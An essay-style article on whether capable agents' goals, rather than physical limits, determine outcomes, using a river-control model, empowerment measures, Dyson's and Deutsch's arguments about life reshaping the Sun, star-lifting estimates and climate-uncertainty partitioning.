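# Do physical constraints still limit what powerful agents bring about?

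## What does it mean for values, rather than facts, to decide an outcome?

An agent is anything that pursues goals using some picture of the world, such as a person, a village, a company, a state or perhaps a machine. A weak agent can change little around it, so the best way to predict what will happen near it is to study its surroundings. A strong agent gets more of what it wants, so a forecaster has to study the agent as well. A stronger version of this idea is that, with enough capability, physical constraints would hardly matter and the goals of capable agents would decide outcomes. Whether that is right depends partly on what it means for a goal to decide an outcome, since goals have no physical effect unless an agent can act on them.

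Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report on the dangers of advanced AI, gives examples of how much humans have already changed the world, including the city of Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon Mine, an enormous open pit in Utah. Geology explains why there is copper under Bingham Canyon, but explaining the pit requires mentioning that people wanted the copper. Carlsmith adds that the humans with real power have mostly been groups with technology, and a small group with modest technology is enough to illustrate the idea.

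### A village and its river

A village stands beside a river with a gauge post in the water. The *outcome* of interest is the river's height at that post at midsummer. An outcome is always a physical state of affairs at a stated time and scale. The time and scale matter because villagers who control the midsummer height at the post may be unable to control the height ten miles downstream, or at the same spot in a century.

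The villagers' *values*, or goals, are whatever determines how they rank these heights and so guides their choices. Barge owners want deep water, for example, while farmers on the flood plain want it shallow. Harmful goals count too, such as wanting to drown a neighbouring village. The village's *feasible set* is the heights it could bring about from its current situation, and its *capability* is how large and varied that set is, given its knowledge, tools and resources. A village with only buckets has a tiny feasible set, and a reservoir with pumps would make it much larger.

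Left alone, the river would stand at *n*. The village wants it at *v*, and its equipment can raise or lower the level by at most *c*. If *v* is within *c* of *n*, the village gets exactly *v*. If *v* is above *n* + *c*, it gets *n* + *c*, and if *v* is below *n* − *c*, it gets *n* − *c*. In this example, *n* is 10 marks in a dry year and 14 in a wet one, and *v* is 20 when the barge owners run the council and 4 when the farmers do.

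| *c* | Dry year, barge owners | Wet year, barge owners | Dry year, farmers | Wet year, farmers | Effect of changing *n* | Effect of changing *v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 15 | 9 | 13 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 16 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 16 | 20 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| 8 | 18 | 20 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 14 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 16 |

At *c* = 1, a wet year instead of a dry one moves the river by four marks and a change of council moves it by two, so a forecaster who can find out about only one of them should find out about the weather. At *c* = 20, the weather makes no difference and a change of council moves the river by sixteen marks, so the forecaster should find out about the council instead.

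At *c* = 8, the barge owners fall two marks short in a dry year and the farmers fall two marks short in a wet one, while in the other two cases the village gets what it wants. The weather moves the river by two marks and values move it by fourteen. Capability can grow for quite a while and make values matter more without making nature matter any less. From *c* = 2 to *c* = 6, the effect of values triples, while the effect of the weather stays at four marks, the same as when the village used buckets. The weather's effect starts to shrink only above *c* = 6, and it disappears at *c* = 10, when either council can get the river level it wants in either year.

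### A claim about what would have happened otherwise

The two right-hand columns rest on a counterfactual test, which changes one input, holds the others fixed, and measures how far the outcome moves. Records of the river can't replace this test. Suppose that each year villagers want whatever river level the weather has already brought. Their wishes match the river in every year on record but have no effect on it. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) adopts this interventionist standard from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Under this standard, finding the causal effect of one thing on another requires either intervening to vary the first or having a causal model good enough to stand in for the experiment.

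The test gives an amount, not a yes or a no, and the amount depends on which alternatives one compares. Suppose a freak flood would bring the river to 60. With *c* = 20 the village can get it down to 40, and it will do that whether it wanted 20 or 4, so a change of values now moves the outcome by nothing. Or suppose that both factions want roughly the same thing, 19 marks and 20. Then even a village with total command of its river gets nearly the same river under either council. "Values decide the outcome" is short for something longer: over this range of circumstances and this range of goals, the goals make more difference than the circumstances do. (With many uncertain inputs, the same comparison becomes a division of the total uncertainty between nature and human choice.)

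How the goal varies also matters, because a weak agent's values can determine the direction of the outcome, but beyond that, how much the agent wants makes no difference. At *c* = 1 in a dry year, for example, a council that wants 20 marks and one that wants 200 both end up with 11.

### Values are facts too

The contrast between values and facts is useful but imprecise, because what someone values is itself a physical fact. A village's wish for 20 marks consists of the states of some brains, some ink in a minute book, and perhaps the setting of an automatic gate. Carlsmith lists some of the brain's physical limits: it runs on about 20 watts, its neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, and it has to fit inside a skull.

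The same physical laws hold as *c* rises from 1 to 20. Water still runs downhill and pumps still need power. A complete physical description of the valley would explain the river's height equally well whether the villagers had buckets or pumps. But to get a different height, one would mostly have to change the rainfall if they had buckets, and their preferences if they had pumps. Rainfall is outside the agent and preferences are inside it, so "values rather than facts" more precisely means "facts inside the agent rather than facts outside it". Capability depends on both kinds of fact, since *c* reflects the villagers' skill as well as the pumps, the power lines and the shape of the valley.

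Where a goal came from doesn't settle how much the outcome depends on it. The farmers may well want shallow water because of generations of floods, in which case the river shaped the values that now shape the river. But the counterfactual test is about what would happen if the village's goal were different now, with the same weather. Two villages on identical rivers can come to want different levels, through a quarrel or a good year for barges, and if both have strong pumps, their rivers will then differ.

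### Binding limits and what they cost

A constraint *binds* if loosening it would change what the agent brings about, and is *slack* otherwise. In the dry year at *c* = 8, the pumping limit binds for the barge owners, who get 18 and would get 19 with one more unit of pumping. The same limit is slack for the farmers, because they already have their 4 marks. The pumps, the river and the weather are identical in both cases, so working out which of the valley's physical limits bind requires knowing what the village wants as well as surveying the valley.

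Some goals have a fixed target, and power beyond what is needed to reach it makes no difference. A village that wants the river at 20 marks and can shift it by 10 has no use for an eleventh unit. An agent that wants "as much as possible" has no such target and always meets a limit somewhere. If the council wants the river as high as possible, then at *c* = 20 it gets 30 marks in a dry year and 34 in a wet one, so rainfall again changes the outcome by four marks, as it did when the village had buckets. Better pumps only change the level at which the village has to stop. If the council wants the river as low as possible, then at *c* = 20 it can empty the river in either year, but it can't go lower than empty. The goal still determines whether there is a flood or a dry bed, but the exact height depends on the limits.

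Economists and engineers measure how hard a limit binds by its *shadow price*. Brown University's *Lecture 10* (2022), a set of course notes on optimisation, defines this as the change in the best attainable result when the limit rises by one unit. For barge owners who want 20 marks in a dry year, the shadow price of pumping capacity *c* is one mark per unit up to *c* = 10 and zero after that. For a council that wants the river as high as possible, the shadow price is one mark per unit at every *c*.

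The notes give an example with several limits, which is to maximise 3*x*₁ + 5*x*₂ subject to *x*₁ ≤ 4, 2*x*₂ ≤ 12 and 3*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ ≤ 18, with neither quantity below zero. One can read this as a workshop with two products, which earn 3 and 5 apiece. A mould can make at most four of product one, a kiln is available for 12 hours for product two, and both products share 18 hours of labour. The best plan is to make two of product one and six of product two, for a profit of 36. An extra kiln hour raises the profit to 37.5, so its shadow price is 1.5. An extra hour of labour raises it to 37, so its shadow price is 1. A bigger mould adds no profit, because the workshop makes only two of product one, so the mould's shadow price is zero.

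That last result holds for well-behaved problems in general. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* gives the rule, known as complementary slackness, that a limit with room to spare has a shadow price of zero.

However, a limit's price can rise from zero when another limit is loosened. If the workshop has 30 hours of labour instead of 18, the best plan becomes four and six, the profit rises to 42, and six hours of labour go unused. Labour's price drops to zero, and the mould's price rises from zero to three, although the mould itself has not changed. An agent that removes its worst limit will often run into another. The bounds that Boyd and colleagues derive guarantee that loosening a limit with a small price will gain little, but they don't guarantee that tightening it will lose little. For example, an extra roomful of air is worth nothing to most people on most days, but they would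 notice at once if the supply stopped.

### Capability in bits

The river model represents capability with a single number. Real agents can change many things at once, so a more general measure would help. The best-known candidate is *empowerment*, which *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) proposes as a measure of an agent's potential to affect its surroundings. The paper starts from the observation that sugar around a bacterium, rank in a troop of chimpanzees and money in a bank account each give an agent more options. Empowerment is an attempt to count those options in the same way for all three.

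The definition comes from the theory of communication. Think of the agent's actions as messages that it sends into the world, and of the later state of the world, as the agent's own senses register it, as the message received. The mutual information between action *A* and later state *S* is the uncertainty about *S* beforehand minus the uncertainty that remains once one knows *A*:

*I*(*A*; *S*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*)

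Empowerment is the maximum of this quantity over all ways of choosing actions. Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity and measure it in bits. It doesn't depend on what the agent actually does. Klyubin and colleagues suggest imagining the agent with its controller removed and asking what the body alone could do.

Salge and colleagues show that when every action has one certain result, empowerment simplifies to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states within reach. A sluice gate that can put the river at either of two heights gives 1 bit, and a gate with sixteen heights gives 4 bits, since each doubling adds one bit. Action sequences that lead to the same state count only once. Someone on an open grid who can step north, south, east or west or stay put has 3,125 possible sequences of five moves, but those sequences lead to just 61 squares, which gives about 5.9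 bits.

Noise lowers empowerment. If the two-height gate delivers the intended height nine times in ten and the other height otherwise, knowing the setting leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the river, so empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.531. If the gate delivers the intended height only five times in ten, empowerment falls to zero, because both heights still occur but the village's setting doesn't affect which one. A sixteen-height gate that works nine times in ten, with its errors spread evenly over the other fifteen heights, gives about 3.14 bits instead of 4.

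Empowerment includes only changes that the agent can sense, so a village that pollutes a well it never tests has changed the world without gaining any empowerment. It also measures the capacity of a body in its surroundings, not the skill of whoever controls it. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) states that this capacity belongs to the physical system, and that any actual way of running the system may achieve less.

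Nor do goals appear anywhere in the formula. With *c* = 8 in a dry year, the village can put the river at any of the 17 whole marks from 2 to 18, which comes to 4.09 bits. If it wants 20, all that reach does not get it there. A neighbouring village with a crude gate that offers only 10 or 20 has a single bit and gets exactly the river it wants. (Wide reach does serve many different goals, and theorems on power-seeking build on that.)

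*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an extreme example of the gap between empowerment and the ability to reach one's goals. A person has one of four goals, and an interface determines what their actions can affect. One interface offers seven switches that have no bearing on any of the goals. Over three steps, it gives the person 9 bits of empowerment but no chance of reaching any goal. The other freezes the switches and lets the person act on the goals directly. It gives only 3.7 bits, but the person can reach whichever goal they hold.

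The same authors study a quantity closer to the question about values, goal revelation, which is the mutual information between a person's goal and the course that events then take. It is zero if events would run the same way whatever the goal, and they prove that it never exceeds empowerment. In 50,000 randomly generated one-step situations, goal revelation averaged 0.497 bits and empowerment averaged 0.585. The situations came in batches of fifty, and the one with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation in only 57.8% of the batches. This agreement is weak even though, as they point out, the test favoured agreement. Every outcome was a possible goal, so control over outcomes nobody would pursue could not inflate empowerment.

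Revelation also fails to capture the size of an effect and whether an agent succeeds. In the river model at *c* = 1, the barge owners produce 11 marks in a dry year and the farmers 9, so the gauge fully reveals which faction is in power. At *c* = 20 the figures are 20 and 4, and revelation is still one bit, although the larger gap would matter to people living on the bank. To show the problem with success, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a person with two possible goals who attains either one 90% of the time, with a revelation of 0.9 bits. If the machinery is rewired so that pursuing each goal delivers what pursuing the other would have delivered, revelation stays at 0.9 bits but the success rate falls to zero. Such a person *influences* the outcome, since their acts change it, but does not *steer* it, since the change does not follow their goals. The zero success rate assumes that the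 person carries on as before. Someone who noticed the swap could switch actions and succeed 90% of the time again, with no change to the machinery.

### Kinds of constraint

Ignorance kept that person from succeeding, and it is a different kind of limit from a weak pump. It helps to distinguish several kinds of limit, because they can be relaxed in different ways and some cannot be relaxed at all.

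- Laws of nature. No village, however rich, will lift water without spending energy.
- Resources. Cement, electricity and money are finite at any given moment, but a village can often get more of them.
- Time. A reservoir that takes six years to build does nothing for this midsummer.
- Knowledge. Villagers who do not know which lever opens the sluice, or what the river will do next month, cannot use all the reach that their equipment gives them.
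- Other agents. A town upstream may have a dam and wishes of its own, and then the heights within the village's reach depend on what the town does. The usual formula for empowerment covers a single agent and, as *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes, does not extend directly to several that interact. Rain falls without regard to the village's plans, whereas the town can find out about them and change its own.

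## Why would growing capability make the physical future depend on values?

However skilled the villagers become, they can't change the laws of nature, but they can overcome other limits by learning, building, waiting and bargaining. If a civilisation kept doing this until physical law was almost the only limit left, its goals might determine things far larger than the height of a river. Physicists and philosophers have made this argument about the Sun, the galaxy and the whole universe.

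### Dyson and the ban on values

The physicist Freeman Dyson made an early version of the argument in lectures at New York University in 1978, published as *Time without end* (Dyson, 1979). He was responding partly to a book by the physicist Steven Weinberg about the first three minutes of the universe. Weinberg spent 150 pages on those three minutes and five on the entire future, which he summed up by remarking that the more comprehensible the universe seems, the more pointless it also seems.

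Dyson replied that nobody can calculate the long-range future of the universe in detail without including the effects of life and intelligence. This requires asking what intelligent life could do, and also what it would want to do, because it might "guide the physical development of the universe for its own purposes". A physicist forecasting the universe's future therefore has to consider values.

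One of his examples is a closed universe, which eventually stops expanding and collapses. Dyson thought that life in such a universe could not escape being burned up. But he asked whether intelligent beings could break the universe open, by turning matter into radiation and directing energy on a cosmic scale, so that part of it would expand forever. He didn't know. If they could, the shape of space would depend on whether anyone chose to try. (Most of the lectures concern an open universe, where he calculated that life could continue forever on a finite store of energy.)

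Dyson knew he was breaking a rule that the biologist Jacques Monod had stated in 1970: "any mingling of knowledge with values is unlawful, forbidden". Dyson called this a taboo left over from the nineteenth-century fight between evolutionary biologists and the Church, and he pointed out that eighteenth-century astronomers had mixed the two freely. But even if he is right about the history, a rule that came out of a fight can still be sensible.

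A better defence is that there are two ways to mix knowledge with values. A hydrologist who reports that the village council wants 20 marks of water is making a claim about the council, which is true or false whatever the hydrologist wants the river to do, and which improves the forecast. It would be a mistake for the hydrologist to forecast 20 marks out of a personal preference for that level. Dyson's argument about calculation requires only the first kind of mixing. His lectures also contain some of the second, since he admitted that his "philosophical bias" favoured an open universe and that his answers might reflect his optimism. Monod's ban is a reasonable warning against the second kind, but it gives no reason to leave facts about what agents want out of a prediction.

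Dyson's order of work also fits the river model. Before adding life, he calculated what an open universe would do undisturbed, assuming that the laws of physics don't change and that physicists already know the relevant ones. This undisturbed future corresponds to *n*, the height of the river when nobody touches it.

### The colour of the Sun

The physicist David Deutsch applied the argument to the Sun in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997). The standard theory of how stars develop predicts that the Sun will shine steadily for about five billion more years, swell to about a hundred times its present diameter, and finally collapse and cool. This prediction doesn't account for life. If people are still on Earth when the Sun starts to threaten it, they might remove matter from the Sun to save themselves. Deutsch knew of no physics that rules this out, and they would have had billions of years to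 work on it. If they succeeded, the prediction would be wrong even though the theory of stars was correct.

Deutsch concludes that the colour of the Sun ten billion years from now depends on gravity, radiation pressure and nuclear reactions, but also on "politics and economics and the outcomes of wars", on what values people adopt and on how they treat their children. It doesn't depend on the geology of Venus or the craters of the Moon. He argues that nobody can forecast the Sun without taking a position on what people will know and choose to do. He isn't predicting that people will control the Sun. They might emigrate or refrigerate the Earth instead, or they might start to quarry the Sun much earlier for its material.

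Deutsch argues that life can matter physically despite its small scale, because mass and energy are poor guides to what affects what. A solar flare could sterilise the Earth and affect the Sun no more than a raindrop affects an erupting volcano. Yet by his figures, all the humans alive in the third century BC weighed about ten million tonnes, and people in that century built the Great Wall of China, which weighs about three hundred million. Plants produced all the oxygen in the atmosphere, about a thousand trillion tonnes. These examples show that a small mass can control a larger one, but not that it can control a mass of any size. The Sun is almost seven billion billion times as massive as the wall, and whether people could alter it depends on the method and the energy required.

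Another problem is that the future can depend on people without depending on their values. Suppose a war nobody wanted kills everyone who might have altered the Sun. The Sun's later colour would then result from human affairs but not from anyone's goals. Deutsch's list contains both kinds of dependence, but only dependence on people's goals supports the claim that values decide the outcome.

### What it would take to change a star

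Removing matter from a star is called star-lifting, an idea David Criswell popularised in 1985. A lighter star has less pressure in its core, so it burns its hydrogen more slowly. Scoggins and Kipping (2022), in *Lazarus Stars*, calculated how quickly someone would have to remove matter from the Sun to keep the sunlight reaching Earth constant. They did not address the engineering, and they considered two cases.

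If the removed matter stays close to the Sun, inside the Earth's orbit, the orbit doesn't change, so the Sun's luminosity *L* has to stay constant. If the matter leaves the solar system, the Sun's pull weakens and the Earth drifts outwards, with an orbital radius inversely proportional to the Sun's mass *M*. Sunlight weakens with the square of distance, so *L* × *M*² has to stay constant instead. The Sun can then brighten slightly, and people don't have to remove quite as much matter.

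The rate is around 2 × 10¹⁹ kilograms a year, about 2% of the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres. The Sun would normally burn hydrogen in its core for about 10 billion years, of which 4.6 billion have passed. Scoggins and Kipping estimate that starting star-lifting today would extend the total to about 20 billion years if the removed matter stays close and about 16 billion if it leaves.

Lifting that much matter against the Sun's gravity takes about 4 × 10³⁰ joules a year. That is 0.03% of the Sun's output, but about 740,000 times the energy of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A less efficient method, heating the Sun's surface until gas escapes, would take about 3% of the output. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (Harry, 2026) describes how machines might do this by mining Mercury for metal and building a fleet of orbiting mirrors, which would focus sunlight on a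 small patch of the Sun until the gas there moved fast enough to escape. Harry estimates that removing 5 × 10¹⁹ kilograms a year would take about 1% of the Sun's output and 0.7% of Mercury's mass, but warns that collisions might make such a fleet impossible to maintain for long.

The number of years gained is uncertain. Scoggins and Kipping treat a Sun reduced to a certain mass as if it had always had that mass. They acknowledge that this is an approximation, because the real Sun's core would already have used up much of its fuel. Harry instead simulated the Sun itself from the present day, at his higher rate of mass removal, until its core hydrogen was nearly gone. The table gives his results in billions of years from now.

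| Event | Sun left alone | Sun with star-lifting |
|---|---|---|
| Earth leaves the habitable zone | 1.7 | 9.2 |
| Hydrogen in the core runs out | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| Sun reaches its peak as a red giant | 7.7 | 10.2 |
| Sun becomes a white dwarf | 7.8 | 10.4 |

Star-lifting extends the hydrogen-burning stage by only 0.4 billion years here, compared with the 6 or 10 billion that Scoggins and Kipping found. The ageing core is probably the main reason. But the Earth stays habitable for 7.5 billion years longer because the Sun is dimmer. When the Sun's core hydrogen runs out, its luminosity is 0.88 times today's instead of 1.55 times.

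Deutsch's claim about colour holds up well in this simulation. Ten billion years from now, the Sun is a white dwarf if people leave it alone and a red giant if they alter it. However, star-lifting at this rate only delays the red giant phase. To prevent it, people would have to remove matter much faster. Scoggins and Kipping suggest that removing it ten times as fast, using at most a third of the Sun's energy output, could eventually turn the Sun into a red dwarf, a small, faint star that burns for trillions of years.

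People could also leave the Sun alone and move the Earth. Repeated close passes by asteroids could gradually push the Earth outwards, using about a millionth of the energy needed for the less energy-intensive kind of star-lifting. A civilisation that cared only about keeping the Earth habitable for a few billion years might choose this, and the Sun would then develop as the standard theory predicts. A civilisation with the same technology that wanted its star to last as long as possible would turn the Sun into a red dwarf. So the Sun's future can depend on what a civilisation wants, even when we know everything about its capability.

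### Forbidden or achievable

Deutsch later turned the example of the Sun into a general principle. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he proposes that every physical transformation is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable "given the right knowledge". This is often called his dichotomy.

Deutsch (2012) argues in *Constructor Theory* that if no law of nature forbids a transformation, no permanent obstacle can prevent people from carrying it out. A lack of knowledge or wealth is what Deutsch calls a "parochial" obstacle, a fact about people's situation that could change. If an obstacle would remain whatever anyone knew, the statement that it always remains would itself be a law of nature, and that law would forbid the transformation.

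"Achievable" has a technical meaning here. No real machine is perfect, so Deutsch counts a transformation as possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately and reliably something could perform it. He adds that explaining how almost any possible transformation could happen means explaining how people create the necessary knowledge and decide to use it in that way rather than another. Deutsch therefore includes moral knowledge among the things that determine what happens.

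### Technological maturity and the plastic world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers where this process might end. He uses *technological maturity* to mean having capabilities close to the most that physical law permits. His book *Deep Utopia* (2024) imagines that humanity reaches this condition, with the help of advanced AI, and asks what people would then have left to do. He calls such a world "plastic", because its inhabitants can reshape almost anything in it, including their own bodies and minds. People who are bored could find something interesting to do, or they could alter their brains so that they no longer get bored. (Some wants would remain out of reach, since no technology can put everyone in first place.)

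This complicates the idea that values decide outcomes, because agents can change their values too. In a dry year, the barge owners want the river at 20 marks but can only raise it to 18. In a plastic world, they could edit themselves to want 18. The physical limit would be the same, but it would no longer keep them from getting what they want, and they would have no use for a bigger pump.

In that case, the barge owners' earlier values decided the outcome if they had firm views about what they should want and edited themselves to match. But if they chose whichever desire was easiest to satisfy, the river and the pumps determined their new goal. Total control over oneself could therefore restore some of the influence that nature lost when agents gained control over the world. Whether it does depends on how attached agents are to their present goals.

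### The argument in four premises

Together, these writers' arguments rest on four premises.

1. Knowledge keeps growing.
2. Knowledge turns into control over physical outcomes.
3. Agents use that control for their own ends.
4. Agents survive long enough for their control to reach the outcome in question.

If all four are true and agents could have had different goals, their goals will eventually make more difference to the physical future than their surroundings do.

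The history of science supports the premise that knowledge keeps growing. As Deutsch recounts, a century ago nobody knew what powered the Sun, and the best physics implied that it could not have been shining for more than a hundred million years. Physicists can now predict its size and temperature billions of years ahead. But this growth may not continue. The science journalist John Horgan admires Deutsch's book, but in *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* he describes as delusional the hope that science will keep making the world more comprehensible. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane suspected that the universe is stranger than humans can imagine, and Richard Dawkins has agreed, since human brains did not evolve to understand everything.

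In *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, Deutsch told Horgan that the only insurmountable obstacles to creating knowledge are the laws of physics. If he is right, progress doesn't have to stop, but it still might, because a society could lose interest in science or suppress it. The argument about the Sun, though, doesn't require knowledge to grow forever. Star-lifting requires a great deal of engineering knowledge, but humans already understand roughly what it would involve.

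The dichotomy is the main support for the premise that knowledge turns into control, but critics have asked whether it has any content. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, a sympathetic blog post, considers the complaint that it is a tautology: if we know how to solve a problem, then we know how to solve it. The post answers that the important part of the claim is that only physical law stands in the way. That part has content, because someone who believed that some things are permanently beyond human reach, even though no law forbids them, would deny it.

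A more serious complaint is that "given the right knowledge" leaves out the time and resources a transformation needs. Knowing how to lift matter from the Sun is of little use to someone without a fleet of mirrors. Deutsch replies that these belong in the description of the transformation, since his principle covers transformations performed in a given time with given resources. Conservation of energy forbids lifting 2 × 10¹⁹ kilograms from the Sun each year with the output of a single power station, but lifting the same amount with 1% of the Sun's output is a different task.

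*Constructor Theory* illustrates this with the task of turning a mass *m* of hydrogen into a larger mass *M* of gold, using at most an energy *E*. Relativity makes this impossible if *E* is less than (*M* − *m*)*c*², where *c* is the speed of light, and the true minimum is presumably higher. On a graph of energy against the mass of hydrogen, the line marking the minimum energy needed to make the gold also separates the possible tasks from the impossible ones.

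This is a good reply to the objection that the dichotomy ignores the resources and effort a task takes, but it makes the dichotomy less useful for predicting what anyone will do. An agent also has to obtain the resources and build the equipment. Deutsch calls a task that includes all these preliminaries "pharaonic", after the pharaoh who ordered his slaves to find their own materials for making bricks. He accepts that whether such a task is possible depends on local conditions as well as the laws of nature. Real agents always face pharaonic tasks. In the village example, the dichotomy describes the widest feasible set any agent could have, but what happens to the river depends on the village's current feasible set.

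Time raises a similar difficulty. The reservoir takes six years to build, so the village can't have it by this midsummer, but a village that started six years ago would have one. The dichotomy can accommodate this by treating the two villages as different starting points, but time still limits what this village can bring about.

There may also be knowledge that nobody can obtain. Suppose a spy encrypts a message by adding a random digit to each digit of the text, then burns the only copy of the random digits. No law of physics forbids decoding the message, since anyone who had those digits could do it in minutes. But studying the coded message doesn't help, because every possible message of that length matches some string of digits. The fire may have left traces of the digits in its light, but nobody can catch up with that light, so the laws of physics keep the digits out of reach.

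Deutsch's framework allows for cases like this. *Constructor Theory of Probability* (2015) states that calling a task possible doesn't imply that it will happen, because perhaps nobody will ever build anything that performs it. A machine with the right digits in its memory would break no physical law, and someone could build one by a lucky guess. The example is therefore compatible with the dichotomy, but it shows that "achievable" can include things no agent could realistically achieve. The argument about values requires control that agents will actually have.

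Much of what agents do to the world is unintended, even though the premise that they use their control for their own ends seems almost true by definition. Plants filled the atmosphere with oxygen without intending to. A village that raises its river for barges may flood a meadow that everyone liked. Deutsch holds that all evils are due to a lack of knowledge, which implies that unwanted side effects should become rarer as knowledge grows. This is plausible for the meadow, since the villagers would have foreseen the flood with better surveying. It is less plausible when people foresee a side effect and none of them has enough reason to stop it, because control over a physical process can grow faster than a group's ability to agree on how to use it.

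Survival is the hardest premise to support when the task is as slow as altering a star. At Harry's rate, removing 1% of the Sun's mass would take 400 million years. To have an even chance of lasting that long, a civilisation would need an average risk of ending below about one in 580 million per year. Humanity has no evidence that it can keep its risk that low, although a civilisation that had spread to many places might be much harder to destroy. Deutsch thinks pessimism about survival is misguided, but when Horgan asked what worried him most, he named weapons of mass destruction in the hands of people with evil ideologies.

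He also argues that his conclusion applies even to pessimists. The laws of physics don't imply that humans will destroy themselves, so anyone who predicts a natural future for the Sun because they expect humans to do so is relying on a theory of human affairs. This is correct, and it supports Dyson's point about what a forecaster has to consider. But it doesn't show that values will decide the Sun's future. If humans are very likely to die out soon, a forecaster can consider their values, conclude that those values will probably make no difference, and base the forecast on physics alone.

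Other civilisations could make the argument true elsewhere even if humans fail. Deutsch points out that anyone who predicts how many stars of each colour the galaxy contains assumes that intelligent beings have not switched off too many of them. That assumption has worked so far, and he accepts that the observations fit a universe with no intelligent life outside the solar system. Such life may be rare or young, may seldom last, or may have little interest in changing stars. The observations can't yet distinguish between these explanations, and only some would weaken the argument.

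## Do human choices already outweigh natural forces anywhere?

People have altered the air, the land and at least one disease, though never a star. Researchers have estimated how different the first three would be if people had acted otherwise.

Researchers usually compare the effects of several uncertain inputs by dividing up the *variance*, which is the average squared distance of the possible outcomes from their mean. In the river example, the four possible heights at *c* = 2 (a wet or dry year under either council) have a variance of 8, to which the weather and the council each contribute 4. At *c* = 6, the weather still contributes 4 but the council contributes 36, so values account for 90% of the variance.

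### Dividing up the uncertainty about temperature

Climate scientists have done the same calculation for the planet. In *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, Hawkins and Sutton (2009) took predictions from 15 climate models, each run under high, medium and low emissions scenarios. They divided the variance of these 45 predictions into three parts.

- Natural variability is the climate's own fluctuation. They fitted a smooth curve to each prediction and measured how far the temperature strayed from it.
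- Model differences arise because models respond differently to the same emissions. This part is the variance between the models' smooth curves under a single scenario, averaged over the three scenarios.
- Scenario differences are the part that depends on people. Hawkins and Sutton averaged the models under each scenario and took the variance between the three averages.

In most regions, natural variability accounted for 40–60% of the variance in projected average temperatures over the next decade. By the fourth decade, differences between models were the largest source of variance almost everywhere. Differences between scenarios mattered very little for about 30 years, but by the ninth decade they were the largest source over much of the globe, though not near the poles.

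A weakness of this method is that the smooth curve can include slow natural swings, which are then wrongly attributed to emissions. Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020) tested the method in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*, using seven models that other researchers had each run between 16 and 100 times from slightly different starting conditions. Differences between runs of the same model can only come from natural variability. The original method worked well for the whole globe, with a possible error below 20%, but the error could reach 50% for an area as small as the British Isles.

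They also repeated the calculation with an older set of 28 models (CMIP5) and a newer set of 21 (CMIP6). The table gives the global average of the local shares, with natural variability as the remainder.

| Models | Decade | Natural variability | Model differences | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older set | 2015–2024 | 55% | 14% | 31% |
| Older set | 2045–2054 | 9% | 26% | 65% |
| Older set | 2085–2094 | 2% | 24% | 74% |
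| Newer set | 2015–2024 | 58% | 40% | 2% |
| Newer set | 2045–2054 | 9% | 65% | 26% |
| Newer set | 2085–2094 | 1% | 45% | 54% |

The scenarios account for a smaller share in the newer set partly because the newer models differ more in how strongly they respond to greenhouse gases. The newer scenarios also start to diverge in 2014 instead of 2005, so they have had less time to separate.

Emissions that dominate one outcome can have little effect on the forecast of another, such as rain or snow. Lehner and colleagues found that the choice of emissions scenario remains unimportant for precipitation in most places throughout the century. For winter precipitation near Seattle, natural variability still accounts for over 70% of the uncertainty in the century's last years.

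### What the shares do and don't measure

The scenarios' 2% share for 2015–2024 understates people's effect on the climate in that decade, because all the scenarios have the same past and the effects of earlier emissions therefore add nothing to the variance. The world has already warmed by about 1.4°C since pre-industrial times, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026), and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) attributes essentially all of the warming up to the 2010s to human activity. Hawkins and Sutton put the typical natural fluctuation in global temperature from decade to decade at about 0.05°C in the models, and perhaps less in reality, so on this measure the human effect is already more than twenty times as large as natural variability.

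A bigger problem is that researchers choose the scenarios. Lehner and colleagues describe them as "what-if scenarios" with no probabilities attached, so the spread between them is not an estimate of how much human choices are likely to vary. For the four scenarios in the newer set, the IPCC's central estimates of warming by the end of the century are 1.8, 2.7, 3.6 and 4.4°C. Leaving out the highest one cuts the variance between them by 43%. If the other two parts of the total variance stayed the same, the scenarios' share of it at the end of the century would drop from 54% to about 40%, even though people's power over the climate had not changed. The example is realistic, since Hausfather and Peters argued in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020) that emissions as high as those in the top scenario were increasingly implausible. On the other hand, the scenarios leave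 out some things people could do, such as cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere.

The share for model differences doesn't measure the power of nature either. The real climate responds to emissions in one particular way, and the models differ because scientists don't know exactly what that response is. If they knew, the 45% in the bottom row would disappear and the scenarios would account for nearly everything that remained. A forecaster would then have more reason to study people's plans, even though people would have no more control over the temperature than before.

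Comparing scenarios with natural variability avoids the second problem, and the first doesn't affect the comparison much. By the end of the century, human choices affect temperature far more than natural fluctuations do, whether or not the highest scenario is included.

### The mass of things people have made

Human-made objects also literally outweigh the dry mass of all living things. In *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass* (2020), Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues added up the concrete, bricks, asphalt, metal, plastic and other solid materials in everything people had made and were still using. They compared the total with an estimate of dry biomass based on field surveys and satellite data.

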